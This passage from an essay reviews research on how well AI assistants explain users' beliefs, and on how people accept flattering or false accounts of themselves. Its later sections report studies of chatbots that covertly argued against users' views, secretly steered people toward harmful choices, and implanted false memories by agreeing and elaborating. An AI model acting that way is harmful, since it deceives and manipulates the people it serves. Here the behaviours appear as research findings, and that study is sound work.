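|---|---|---|
| How much less likely models were to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one | 38.6% (before May 2024) | 34.3% (May 2024 onwards) |
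| Drop in accuracy for someone else's false belief | 15.5% (before May 2024) | 1.6% (May 2024 onwards) |
| Unsupported claims about the user | 45.1% (GPT-4o-mini, 2024) | 37.6% (GPT-5.4-nano, 2026) |
| ChatGPT's factual recall from memory | 67.9% (2025) | 82.8% (2026) |

Models have improved most clearly at handling other people's false beliefs. They have improved much less at handling the user's own false beliefs, but KaBLE dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest models. Progress in reducing unsupported claims is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unsupported claims among the 12 models, at 35.1 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also from 2026, had a rate of 45.4 percent, no better than GPT-4o-mini.

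The recall figures are OpenAI's own, as reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Better recall should help an assistant keep track of what a user has said, but it can also preserve its own earlier bad guesses. When Chen and colleagues gave models fuller records of what an assistant had proposed, most combinations of model and memory system became more likely to act on proposals the user had ignored.

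No similar comparison exists for flattering motives. Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and the more capable ones generally expected people to be more rational than the less capable ones did. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between predictions and the expected value rule was 0.57 for the small Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for the larger Llama-3-70B and 0.94 for GPT-4o. Greater capability alone may not fix that error. It also cannot make up for missing evidence. If Ruth has never mentioned her flatmate in any conversation, file or email, an assistant with a perfect memory of everything she has written would still have no evidence that the flatmate changed her mind.

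## How accurate AI models are about particular people

No published study appears to have measured how often AI assistants are wrong about why users hold their beliefs. To do so, researchers would need to compare an assistant's explanations with the known causes of people's beliefs. In the closest studies, researchers ask people whether a model's statements about them are right, or test how well a model predicts what a particular person will say.

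In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people's computer screens for at least four days and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 infer why they behaved as they did. It inferred, for example, that one participant turned to productivity apps only after tasks had piled up. Participants rated the accuracy of these inferences from −3 to +3, and the average was 1.30. Plain observations, such as which timer someone used, averaged 1.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some mistakes attributed real behaviour to the wrong cause. One woman, for example, disagreed when the system told her that she drifted to social media or booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work.

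In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that software had drawn from their chat histories, about things like their habits, relationships and goals. Participants rated 77 percent accurate, 7 percent neutral and 16 percent inaccurate. In one case the software had inferred a habit from a single request, and in another it had mistaken a detail in a job description the user had pasted in for a fact about the user. Participants picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the software picked the rest because they were sensitive, so the sample was not random.

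These ratings show how often people agree with statements about themselves, but the same approval rate can result from very different shares of true statements. Suppose people approve of 80 percent of true statements and 40 percent of false ones, as Ruth did in the earlier example. An approval rate of 77 percent would then mean that about 93 percent of the statements were true. If people instead approve of 95 percent of true statements and 70 percent of false ones, the same rate would mean that only 28 percent were true.

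A questionnaire makes a better comparison if people complete it before they see the model's predictions. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for about a month, and a model then predicted their answers to a survey of their values. On a six-point scale, its predictions were exact matches 30 percent of the time and came within one point 64 percent of the time. Random guesses would be exact matches 17 percent of the time. The model sometimes gave a value a low score because the person hadn't mentioned it. One man had rated his concern for his country's security at 5 out of 6 but had never mentioned it in the chats, so the model gave him a 2. An assistant explaining someone's belief could likewise leave out a real cause because the person hadn't mentioned it.

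### What an hour's interview adds

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a longer conversation with a person helps an AI model predict their choices. An AI interviewer asked each of 46 adults ten open questions, covering ten areas of psychology, and then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, including everyday versions of the trolley problem and decisions about sharing money. GPT-5 read the transcripts and predicted what each person had chosen.

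| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The ten main questions and answers | 39.5% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

The interview made almost no difference. Although the sample was small, Su and colleagues calculate that the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones, which 26 of the participants also answered. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, produced the same overall result.

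The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 look for the causes of GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For 85 percent of these errors, it found nothing in the transcript that would help a careful reader tell the person's choice from the alternatives. It attributed the rest to GPT-5 missing relevant evidence, failing to combine it or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family did the same analysis and found no such evidence for about 90 percent of the errors. No human checked either model's judgments.

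Claude had the right answers during that audit, which could have affected what it counted as evidence. In a second audit it had only the transcripts and the dilemmas. It found relevant evidence in 52 percent of cases, most of it weak, and named the option that the evidence favoured. That option matched the person's choice only 35 percent of the time. In the same cases, ignoring what people said about themselves and guessing the most common answer would have been right 48 percent of the time.

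Interviewees mostly talked about their values, fears and ways of coping in general terms. In a dilemma, two values conflict, and knowing that someone cares about both doesn't show which they would give up. Similarly, the assistant's remark that Ruth cares about imposed burdens doesn't show whether she would give up that concern when it conflicts with another value.

When GPT-5 misread useful evidence in the transcripts, it tended to expect people to follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when in fact they had made a pragmatic choice or walked away. There were only 31 such errors, but they are some evidence that models assume people have nobler motives than they do.

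The interviews were more useful for guessing personality. GPT-5 made two guesses at each participant's Myers–Briggs type, one of 16 in a popular but crude classification. One of the guesses was right for 33 percent of participants with the ten main questions alone, and for 54 percent with the follow-up questions added. The follow-up questions barely improved its guesses about the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists more often measure. The evidence is weak because there were only 46 participants, but it suggests that an assistant could describe Ruth's character quite well and still have little idea how she weighs one concern against another.

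### Predicting the reasons people give

Explaining an opinion differs from predicting a choice in a dilemma. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Ruth's question by asking 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules about what people may build where). Participants rated their opinions, said how much reasons such as privacy mattered to them, and answered a chatbot's questions about their thinking.

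Models then used the interviews to predict other answers by the same person. Some questions were about current beliefs, such as whether the person thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. Others were about change, such as how the person's opinion would shift, and how much privacy would matter to it, if the system kept footage for only two days and someone checked it only after a problem. Li and colleagues scored predictions about change leniently, counting them as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

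| | Current beliefs | Changes in belief |
|---|---|---|
| The same people, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best result from any AI system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on that topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with the person's answers on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |

The top row shows how consistent people were with themselves, based on only 13 participants. The best AI systems came within about 7 percentage points of that level for current beliefs but fell 17 points short for changes in belief. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may have narrowed both gaps.

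GPT-4o used what individuals had said. When Li and colleagues gave it another person's interview about the same topic, its accuracy on changes in belief fell to 39.3 percent, no better than with demographic facts alone. But a person's own answers on a different topic didn't help much either. GPT-4o seems to have matched remarks about cameras to questions about cameras without learning how the person reasoned in general. A long record of Ruth's opinions about schools and taxes may therefore help her assistant very little with her views on nuclear power.

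The questions about change matter most for explanation. If an assistant could predict how Ruth would react to a permanent waste repository, it would have some idea whether the waste problem is a sustaining cause of her opposition. Models did worse on these questions, and giving them more of the interview did not noticeably help. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49 percent of the time, though it was 89 percent accurate about the direction of change.

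However, the answer key consists of what participants reported about themselves. The study did not test those reports by changing the rules on surveillance footage and measuring whether people's opinions changed. If a participant wrongly believed that privacy drove their opinion, a model would score better by repeating the mistake than by naming the real cause. The Trump supporters who expected a conviction to change their vote show how wrong people can be about their own reactions. *HugAgent* therefore measures agreement with people's own accounts of their reasons, and warns that participants may have simplified or rationalised.

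### More favourable results

Models do better at predicting ordinary survey answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for roughly two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

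| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

In Park and colleagues' study, the interview alone closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and how consistently people gave the same answers themselves. In Su and colleagues' study, the interview didn't narrow that gap. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues' transcripts contained more relevant information. Even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview, the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

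The two studies' results agree more closely on decisions. Participants in Park and colleagues' study also played five economic games with real money, choosing, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.

The models also predicted personality well. Interviews and surveys raised the correlation between predicted and reported Big Five traits from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people repeated the test. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models only 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as anxiety and resilience. Across the whole group, the correlations between traits in the predictions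 closely matched those in the real answers (R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit).

That fit shows that the models can predict which traits tend to go together, but not that they are right about each person. They also exaggerated the connections, so that a real correlation of 0.30 would typically have become about 0.43 in Gemini 2.5 Flash's predictions. The researchers think the models may be filtering out random errors in people's questionnaire answers, and models that exaggerated more did predict people better. But an assistant that overestimates how closely a trait and an opinion are related may be too quick to explain the opinion by the trait.

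### When more data hardly helps

Digital twins are models that receive a large amount of data about a person and answer questions as if they were that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the people's on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. To calculate accuracy, they divided the distance between the two answers by the scale's range and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833.

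| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it scored when given no information about the person. The correlation improved more because it measures whether twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, and a model with only demographic facts gives 3 for both. If their twins give 3 and 5, the order is right, but each answer is still one point off.

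The correlations were lower than average on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. Twins also tended to give more rational answers than people did, much as GPT-4o did when it predicted choices between gambles. According to Su and colleagues, Ahn, Mao and Lee's *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly found that richer information about people mostly helps models reproduce the average answer to each question and does little to help them capture how individuals differ.

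Park and colleagues found that richer information could make predictions more specific to each person. With only demographic facts, their simulations agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time. With interviews and surveys, agreement with the person rose to 73 percent and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 percent. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the contrast with Peng and colleagues, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and still got modest results. The difference probably has more to do with the questions, since Peng and colleagues tested many new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article, whereas people telling their life story are likely to touch on religion, family and politics.

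### Why predicting a view doesn't explain it

Claude scored 72.8 percent at predicting participants' answers to the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, on other participants' answers, and these scored 72.6 percent. The trees learned which answers tend to occur together but contain no account of why people hold their beliefs, so a model can predict opinions this well without one.

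A model might correctly predict that Ruth opposes nuclear power from the fact that she is a woman who distrusts large companies. Suppose Ruth opposes it because her flatmate changed her mind, while a neighbour with the same profile opposes it because the accident frightened her as a child. The model would be right about both women's opinions, but that would not help it tell which history belonged to whom. Wang's point that a good argument for a decision need not explain it also applies to a good prediction of a belief.

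Poor prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. An assistant asked why someone opposes nuclear power doesn't have to predict her position, only find its cause. But hindsight can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, as Su and colleagues' audits illustrate. When Claude had the answers, it found distinguishing evidence for 63 percent of a sample of 60 correct predictions but for only 15 percent of the wrong ones. When it didn't have them, the presence of evidence had almost no connection with whether a prediction was right. GPT-5 was right 43 percent of the time when Claude found relevant evidence and 41 percent when it found none.

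An assistant explaining a stated belief is in the same position as the auditor who knows the answers. It can search Ruth's messages for anything that fits her opposition to nuclear power, and it will usually find something. If she had said she supported nuclear power, it might have used the same childhood near Three Mile Island to explain why she takes reactor safety seriously and trusts modern designs.

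### How often the accounts are likely to be wrong

The evidence gives no overall error rate, because an assistant's answer combines claims, and a conversation can reveal far more about some of them than about others.

| Claim about Ruth | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| She accepts the waste argument | AI models disagreed with people about their current beliefs 22 to 30 percent of the time in *HugAgent* |
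| She would be less opposed if the waste problem were solved | AI models disagreed with people about changes in their beliefs 31 to 48 percent of the time in *HugAgent* |
| Accident risk matters much more to her than waste | No error rate for assistants |
| Her childhood first turned her against reactors | No error rate for assistants |

The top two rows show rates of disagreement with people who were themselves inconsistent about 15 percent of the time. The first rate is a reasonable guide to how often an assistant would misreport what a user accepts, if they have discussed the subject. The second is a much rougher guide to errors about sustaining causes, because people may be wrong about what would change their minds.

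For attribute weights, the best comparison is with the human observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments. These observers had far more evidence than an assistant usually has, but they were still less accurate than the people they described.

No study comes close to measuring how often assistants are wrong about what led a person to form a belief, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. If nothing Ruth has written distinguishes one history from another, the assistant can only name a cause that is common among people like her. Suppose again that the accident played a part in the views of 30 percent of the opponents who grew up near the plant. An assistant that gave all of them this explanation would be wrong 70 percent of the time. If the figure were 90 percent, the same explanation, based on the same evidence, would be wrong only 10 percent of the time. The error rate therefore depends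 heavily on which beliefs people ask about, and an assistant that does well with common histories could still be wrong about nearly everyone whose history is unusual.

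## Why people accept such accounts, and how accepting them changes beliefs

An explanation that would suit almost anyone can still feel personal to the reader. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, demonstrated this with the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book, including "Security is one of your major goals in life." On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves and rated the sketch 4.26 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

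The students were probably right about most of the statements. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, as most people are. But they were wrong to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed this. Even the most sceptical student, who accepted only five statements, rated the sketch 2 and the questionnaire 4. Forer's explanation was that people have much the same traits and differ in how strong each one is. Someone who reads only her own sketch has no way to notice that it leaves out how strong her traits are. The assistant's remark that Ruth cares about imposed burdens has the same defect, since plenty of people who support nuclear power would say that they care about them too.

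Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, and it is easy to reproduce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online. Eighty-five percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it in their future work.

People are more impressed by a description if they think someone wrote it for them. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which students posing as astrologers gave every volunteer the same horoscope. Volunteers who had supplied no birth information rated its accuracy at 3.24 on average, and those who had supplied their birth month rated it at 3.76. An assistant that mentions Ruth's home town also creates the impression that its description was written for her. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who got relationship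 advice from a model with memory rated it about two-thirds of a standard deviation more personalised than a control group rated theirs.

In a similar study, *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 participants played a simulated investment game and then read made-up predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. Participants typically rated the validity of a favourable AI prediction at about 5.1 out of 7. They rated the personality test about the same and astrology 0.66 points lower. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, whatever the source. People who did well on tests of analytic thinking were no harder to convince.

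Outside the laboratory, *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes Chinese social media users who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes and find the results "scarily" accurate. People are more likely to post about a reading that came true, so these reports are weak evidence of how often users are impressed.

People are much less compliant when they have something to compare the description with. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model score the communication style of 20 employees from 90 days of their meetings and messages. The employees had already scored themselves on the same questionnaire, and could read the conversations behind each of the model's scores. In 411 reviews of particular traits, they agreed with the model 141 times, rejected its view 142 times and moved towards it 73 times. (The rest were unclear.)

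Some of those 73 changes may have been corrections. One participant, who had said that they didn't often make people laugh, changed their mind after seeing the examples. But the model also rated people as more precise than they rated themselves, by 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and some participants who deferred to the model decided that they had been too hard on themselves. They may have been right, or they may have accepted the higher rating because it was flattering.

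### Freud's argument from cures

Critics of psychoanalysis raised this problem long before chatbots existed. If an analyst tells a patient that a forgotten childhood wish lies behind her symptoms, and she agrees and gets better, she may have agreed only because the analyst said so. The critics called this "suggestion". In his *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis* (1917), Sigmund Freud conceded that a doctor can easily get a patient to believe a theory, but he thought a false theory would leave her illness untouched. Her conflicts would be resolved only if the doctor's ideas "tally with what is real" in her.

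The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), called this the Tally Argument and set out what it requires:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of her neurosis.
2. She can't recover from the neurosis without that insight.
3. Patients do recover through psychoanalysis.

If all three are true, the patients who recovered must have received correct interpretations. Grünbaum attacked the second premise. Some neuroses go away untreated, and therapies that offer no insight into childhood seem to work about as well. In 1977, Smith and Glass compared 375 studies of psychotherapy and found little difference between the types. Without the second premise, we would also expect a patient to recover after confidently accepting a false story. Edward Glover had already argued in 1931 that an inexact interpretation could relieve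 symptoms through suggestion, and Freud himself wrote in 1937 that a patient's firm belief in a reconstruction could help as much as a recovered memory.

Freud's defenders have mostly replied that he had better evidence than cures. David Sachs, in *In Fairness to Freud* (1989), pointed to Freud's interpretations of dreams, slips of the tongue and the details of symptoms. Jim Hopkins argued that psychoanalysis extends an ordinary way of explaining people. Someone who sees a man walk to the tap and drink concludes that he was thirsty, because the desire fits the action. No controlled experiment is needed. Grünbaum answered that a shared theme doesn't establish a cause. I think he is right about cases like Ruth's. Her childhood near a damaged reactor and her adult dislike of reactors are very close in theme, but the first did not cause the second.

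Freud's 1937 paper, *Constructions in Analysis*, also proposed a stricter test than agreement. He wrote that a patient's "yes" was worth little unless she then produced new memories that completed the analyst's account. This is an improvement, but it works only if the new memories are independent of the account, since the people who defended swapped photographs also produced details that fit.

Grünbaum's objection removes one reason for thinking the interpretations true, but it doesn't imply that they were false. The same reason is tempting when an assistant explains a user's beliefs. The user may feel relieved or understood after reading the explanation, but a false one could have the same effect.

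### Preferring an AI's version of one's own opinion

People will also accept an AI's statement of their reasons when they have just written their own. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from either the rating, the list or the original paragraph, chosen at random. Participants could edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

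In 63 percent of the 4,503 cases, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own for explaining their opinion to someone. In 52 percent of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had edited the AI's text 23 percent of the time, usually only slightly.

More than half of the writers preferred the AI's paragraph even when the model had seen only a number for their position. A model that knows only that someone is at 85 on a proposal has to make up the reasons, much as an assistant does when it explains a belief from a few facts. But the writers were choosing how to present their case, so the study measures whether people accept a rationale for their position, not whether they accept an explanation of what caused it.

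The paragraphs did misrepresent people. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading rated the writers of the AI-assisted text as more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme, by 4.5. Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make them look more extreme. Yet when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such changes, those writers edited no more often and liked the AI's paragraphs just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbots that side with the user. A note under Ruth's answer that the assistant can make mistakes would probably not make her much more careful.

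### Being told what one is like

Accepting a description can change the person it describes. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution Versus Persuasion as a Means for Modifying Behavior*, tried to stop fifth-graders in Chicago from dropping litter. Adults at the school repeatedly told one class that they were neat and tidy, told a second class that they should be, and left a third alone. The first class improved considerably more than the second. In another experiment, on mathematics, second-graders who were told that they were able or hard-working also did better than those who were urged to be.

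Miller and colleagues thought that urging fails partly because it is insulting, since telling a child to be tidy implies that the child isn't. Describing the child as tidy isn't insulting and doesn't look like an attempt at persuasion. Their litter experiment compared whole classes, so differences between the classes could explain some of the result, but experiments with individual adults point the same way. *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) found that donors whom a canvasser had called charitable later gave more to another cause than donors who hadn't been told this.

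"You care a lot about not putting burdens on people who never agreed to carry them" is a description of this kind. It is flattering, and Ruth has no reason to suspect that anyone is trying to change her. It could make her care somewhat more about burdens. But Ruth may read her description only once, whereas the children heard theirs many times from adults they knew.

### What listing reasons does to an attitude

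Timothy Wilson, who ran some of the 1977 experiments with Nisbett, later studied what happens when people try to explain their preferences. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with a panel of trained tasters (a correlation of 0.55). Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the panel (0.11).

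In a 1993 experiment by Wilson and others, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first had to analyse their reasons chose different kinds of posters from the rest and were less happy with their choices a few weeks later.

Wilson's explanation was that people asked for reasons report whatever comes to mind easily and is easy to put into words. They then assume those reasons fairly represent their feelings and adjust their attitude to match. For example, it is easier to say that a jam is lumpy than to say why it tastes good. The waste argument is easier for Ruth to express than her dread of reactors, so if she tried to explain her opposition, she might come to think of it as being about waste. If an assistant supplies that argument, she doesn't have to search for a reason herself.

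These effects aren't universal. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn reported in 1989 that listing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about a subject more than those of people who knew a lot. Wilson also often found that people's attitudes changed in different directions depending on which reasons came to mind, so the average can stay about the same even when individual attitudes change.

### Memories that a chatbot suggested

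In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the place where the robbers left their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered on a form, and others answered a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to agree with their answers and elaborate on them.

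The chatbot misled people on 36 percent of the misleading questions, about 1.7 times the rate for the form and more than three times the rate for people who were asked no misleading questions. A week later, the chatbot group still had as many false memories. In a later study from the same laboratory, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people either discussed an article with a chatbot or read a summary of it. Those whose chatbot inserted false details remembered more things that weren't in the article than those who read a misleading summary.

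Both chatbots had instructions to mislead, and the memories concerned a video or article people had seen once. Ruth's childhood memories are older and matter more to her. People can acquire false childhood memories too. In a 2023 replication of a well-known experiment, Murphy and colleagues judged that 35 percent of 123 adults had come to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, an event the researchers had made up. But those participants believed the story came from their families.

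An assistant can ask a misleading question without bad intentions. "How did your parents talk about the accident?" assumes that they talked about it. If Ruth offers a vague memory and the assistant replies that this must have been frightening, the assistant has done roughly what Chan and colleagues told their chatbot to do.

### How far AI can move opinions now

Current models are very good at changing people's minds in conversations meant to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that they outperform standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive than every group of humans. Relative to a conversation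 about something else, the models also increased donations to a children's charity by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Most of the effect also faded, with the average shift falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

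An assistant in daily use rarely has the chance to argue at such length. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

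| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a basic income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Rise in ratings of the AI as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

The one-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though there was a small effect on the finer scale. The effect was small partly because basic income never came up in conversation for 40 percent of the covert group. Allowing for this roughly doubles it, to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

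Few people seem to have noticed the covert argument. Users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary version, and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it just as much. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar with chatbots that secretly steered people towards bad choices in imaginary personal problems. People switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases, against 13 percent with an honest chatbot. At least three-quarters called the manipulative chatbots helpful, and fewer than one in ten mentioned a hidden motive. Noticing that someone is trying to persuade you isn't enough to spot what is wrong either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to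 whether people thought their partner had made things up.

None of these experiments tests an assistant's explanation of a user's own belief. The persuaders argued about policies, charities and purchases, and the researchers measured people's positions afterwards. An assistant that explains why Ruth opposes nuclear power isn't trying to change her mind, and it starts by accepting that she opposes it.

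### How a wrong account could come true

If Ruth's flatmate turned her against reactors, she can't change that by coming to believe, however firmly, that Three Mile Island did. But what keeps her opposed can change, and so can how much each consideration influences her.

Suppose her opposition is 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and would still be 80 if the waste problem disappeared. The assistant tells her that she opposes nuclear power because of the waste argument. She likes this explanation, repeats it to friends, and starts reading about repositories because she now thinks of waste as her issue. A year later, a permanent repository would lower her opposition to 74. The assistant's explanation was false at first but has become slightly true. Her opposition is still 80, so a survey that asked only how strongly she opposed nuclear power would record no change.

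For this reason, the small effects in persuasion studies aren't fully reassuring. They concern what people think, and an explanation could change what an opinion depends on without changing the opinion, which might then change later. If Ruth has come to base her objection on waste and a good repository opens, she could change her mind even though waste had nothing to do with why she originally objected.

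An account can also weaken a belief at once. If Ruth is told that she opposes nuclear reactors because of a childhood fright, she might decide that this is a poor reason and trust her opinion less. If the fright never happened, a false claim about her past would have led her to misjudge nuclear power. She might be more receptive to the account if it came from an AI assistant than from her brother, because people are more open to an opposing view when they think that AI wrote it, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but that even an AI instructed to strengthen their views didn't make them more confident. If that holds for explanations, an unflattering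 account of Ruth's reasons might weaken her opposition, but a flattering one would do little to strengthen it.

Most of these changes are probably small. The assistant's paragraph about Ruth is 60 words long, similar in length to the covert arguments about basic income, which averaged about 54 words per conversation. Repetition may not add much either, since users with the most openings for covert argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. In experiments by Argyle et al. (2025), messages tailored to the person were not much more persuasive than generic ones.

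People also have to believe an account before it can change them, and many don't. In *Overweight or about right?*, researchers gave 152 people false feedback about how their weight compared with others'. The feedback changed how people saw themselves only if they found it credible, and 51 did not believe it. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants resisted an AI's attempts to restate their thoughts in their own voice, and one objected that the model "knows nothing about me beyond the written text".

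People who ask why they believe something may be the most open to a wrong answer, because they don't already have their own. They have asked for the explanation, it usually agrees with their opinion, and they have little to check it against. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, false survey answers made to look like participants' own were still affecting some opinions a week later. Nobody has yet measured what a user's belief depends on, given the user a false explanation of that belief, and measured again.

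## How to test whether an account is true

Users may agree with a false account of their beliefs, and a model can predict an opinion correctly without knowing what caused it. Wang therefore separates three things that researchers often treat as one. A model predicts a decision if it gets the choice right. It generates a rationale if it gives reasons that people find coherent and plausible. It explains the decision only if there is good evidence that its account reflects what produced the choice. A system could guess what someone will choose and then write a persuasive story about the guess, so accurate predictions and plausible rationales aren't enough to show that it has explained the decision.

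Wang sets four requirements for anyone who claims that a model has explained a decision:

1. Say exactly what the explanation is about, such as how strongly someone dislikes losses, which rule they follow or which information they look at.
2. Show that the account does better than one from a system that only writes plausible reasons.
3. Use evidence that suits the claim. Eye movements can test a claim about attention, but not one about a moral principle.
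4. Limit the conclusion to the kind of decision and the kind of people in the test.

Suppose a model predicts that a man will refuse a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, and its explanation is that losses hurt him more than equal gains please him. He does refuse, but a general dislike of risk would also explain this. Researchers could then offer him a choice between a certain $100 and a coin toss that pays $210 or nothing. The amounts at stake are the same, but he can no longer lose money. If he takes this toss, dislike of losses is the better explanation, and if he still refuses, dislike of risk is the better one. Wang uses risky choices like these as an example and suggests comparing the model with one that sees only the final choice and writes a reason for it. If both do equally well, the first model's results are evidence only of some general knowledge of psychology.

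Some researchers think prediction matters more than explanation, since an opaque model that predicts well may be more useful than a theory that predicts badly. Wang agrees that such a model may be more useful but sees no reason to call its predictions explanations. Others point out that people also make up reasons after the fact, so expecting more of a model seems unfair. Wang replies that psychologists don't assume people's reports are accurate either. A more modest view is that models can already explain some decisions in limited settings, for example as part of a formal theory of choice. Wang has no objection to this view if the evidence meets the four requirements.

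The most important objection for AI assistants is that explaining is a way of helping someone, so a rationale is good enough if it helps the user understand or challenge a decision. Wang accepts this for rationales that are presented as rationales. I think whether a rationale is good enough depends on what Ruth wants. The waste argument is a good answer if she is preparing for a debate about reactors, but it is a wrong answer if she wants to know why she opposes them, even though she may find it helpful.

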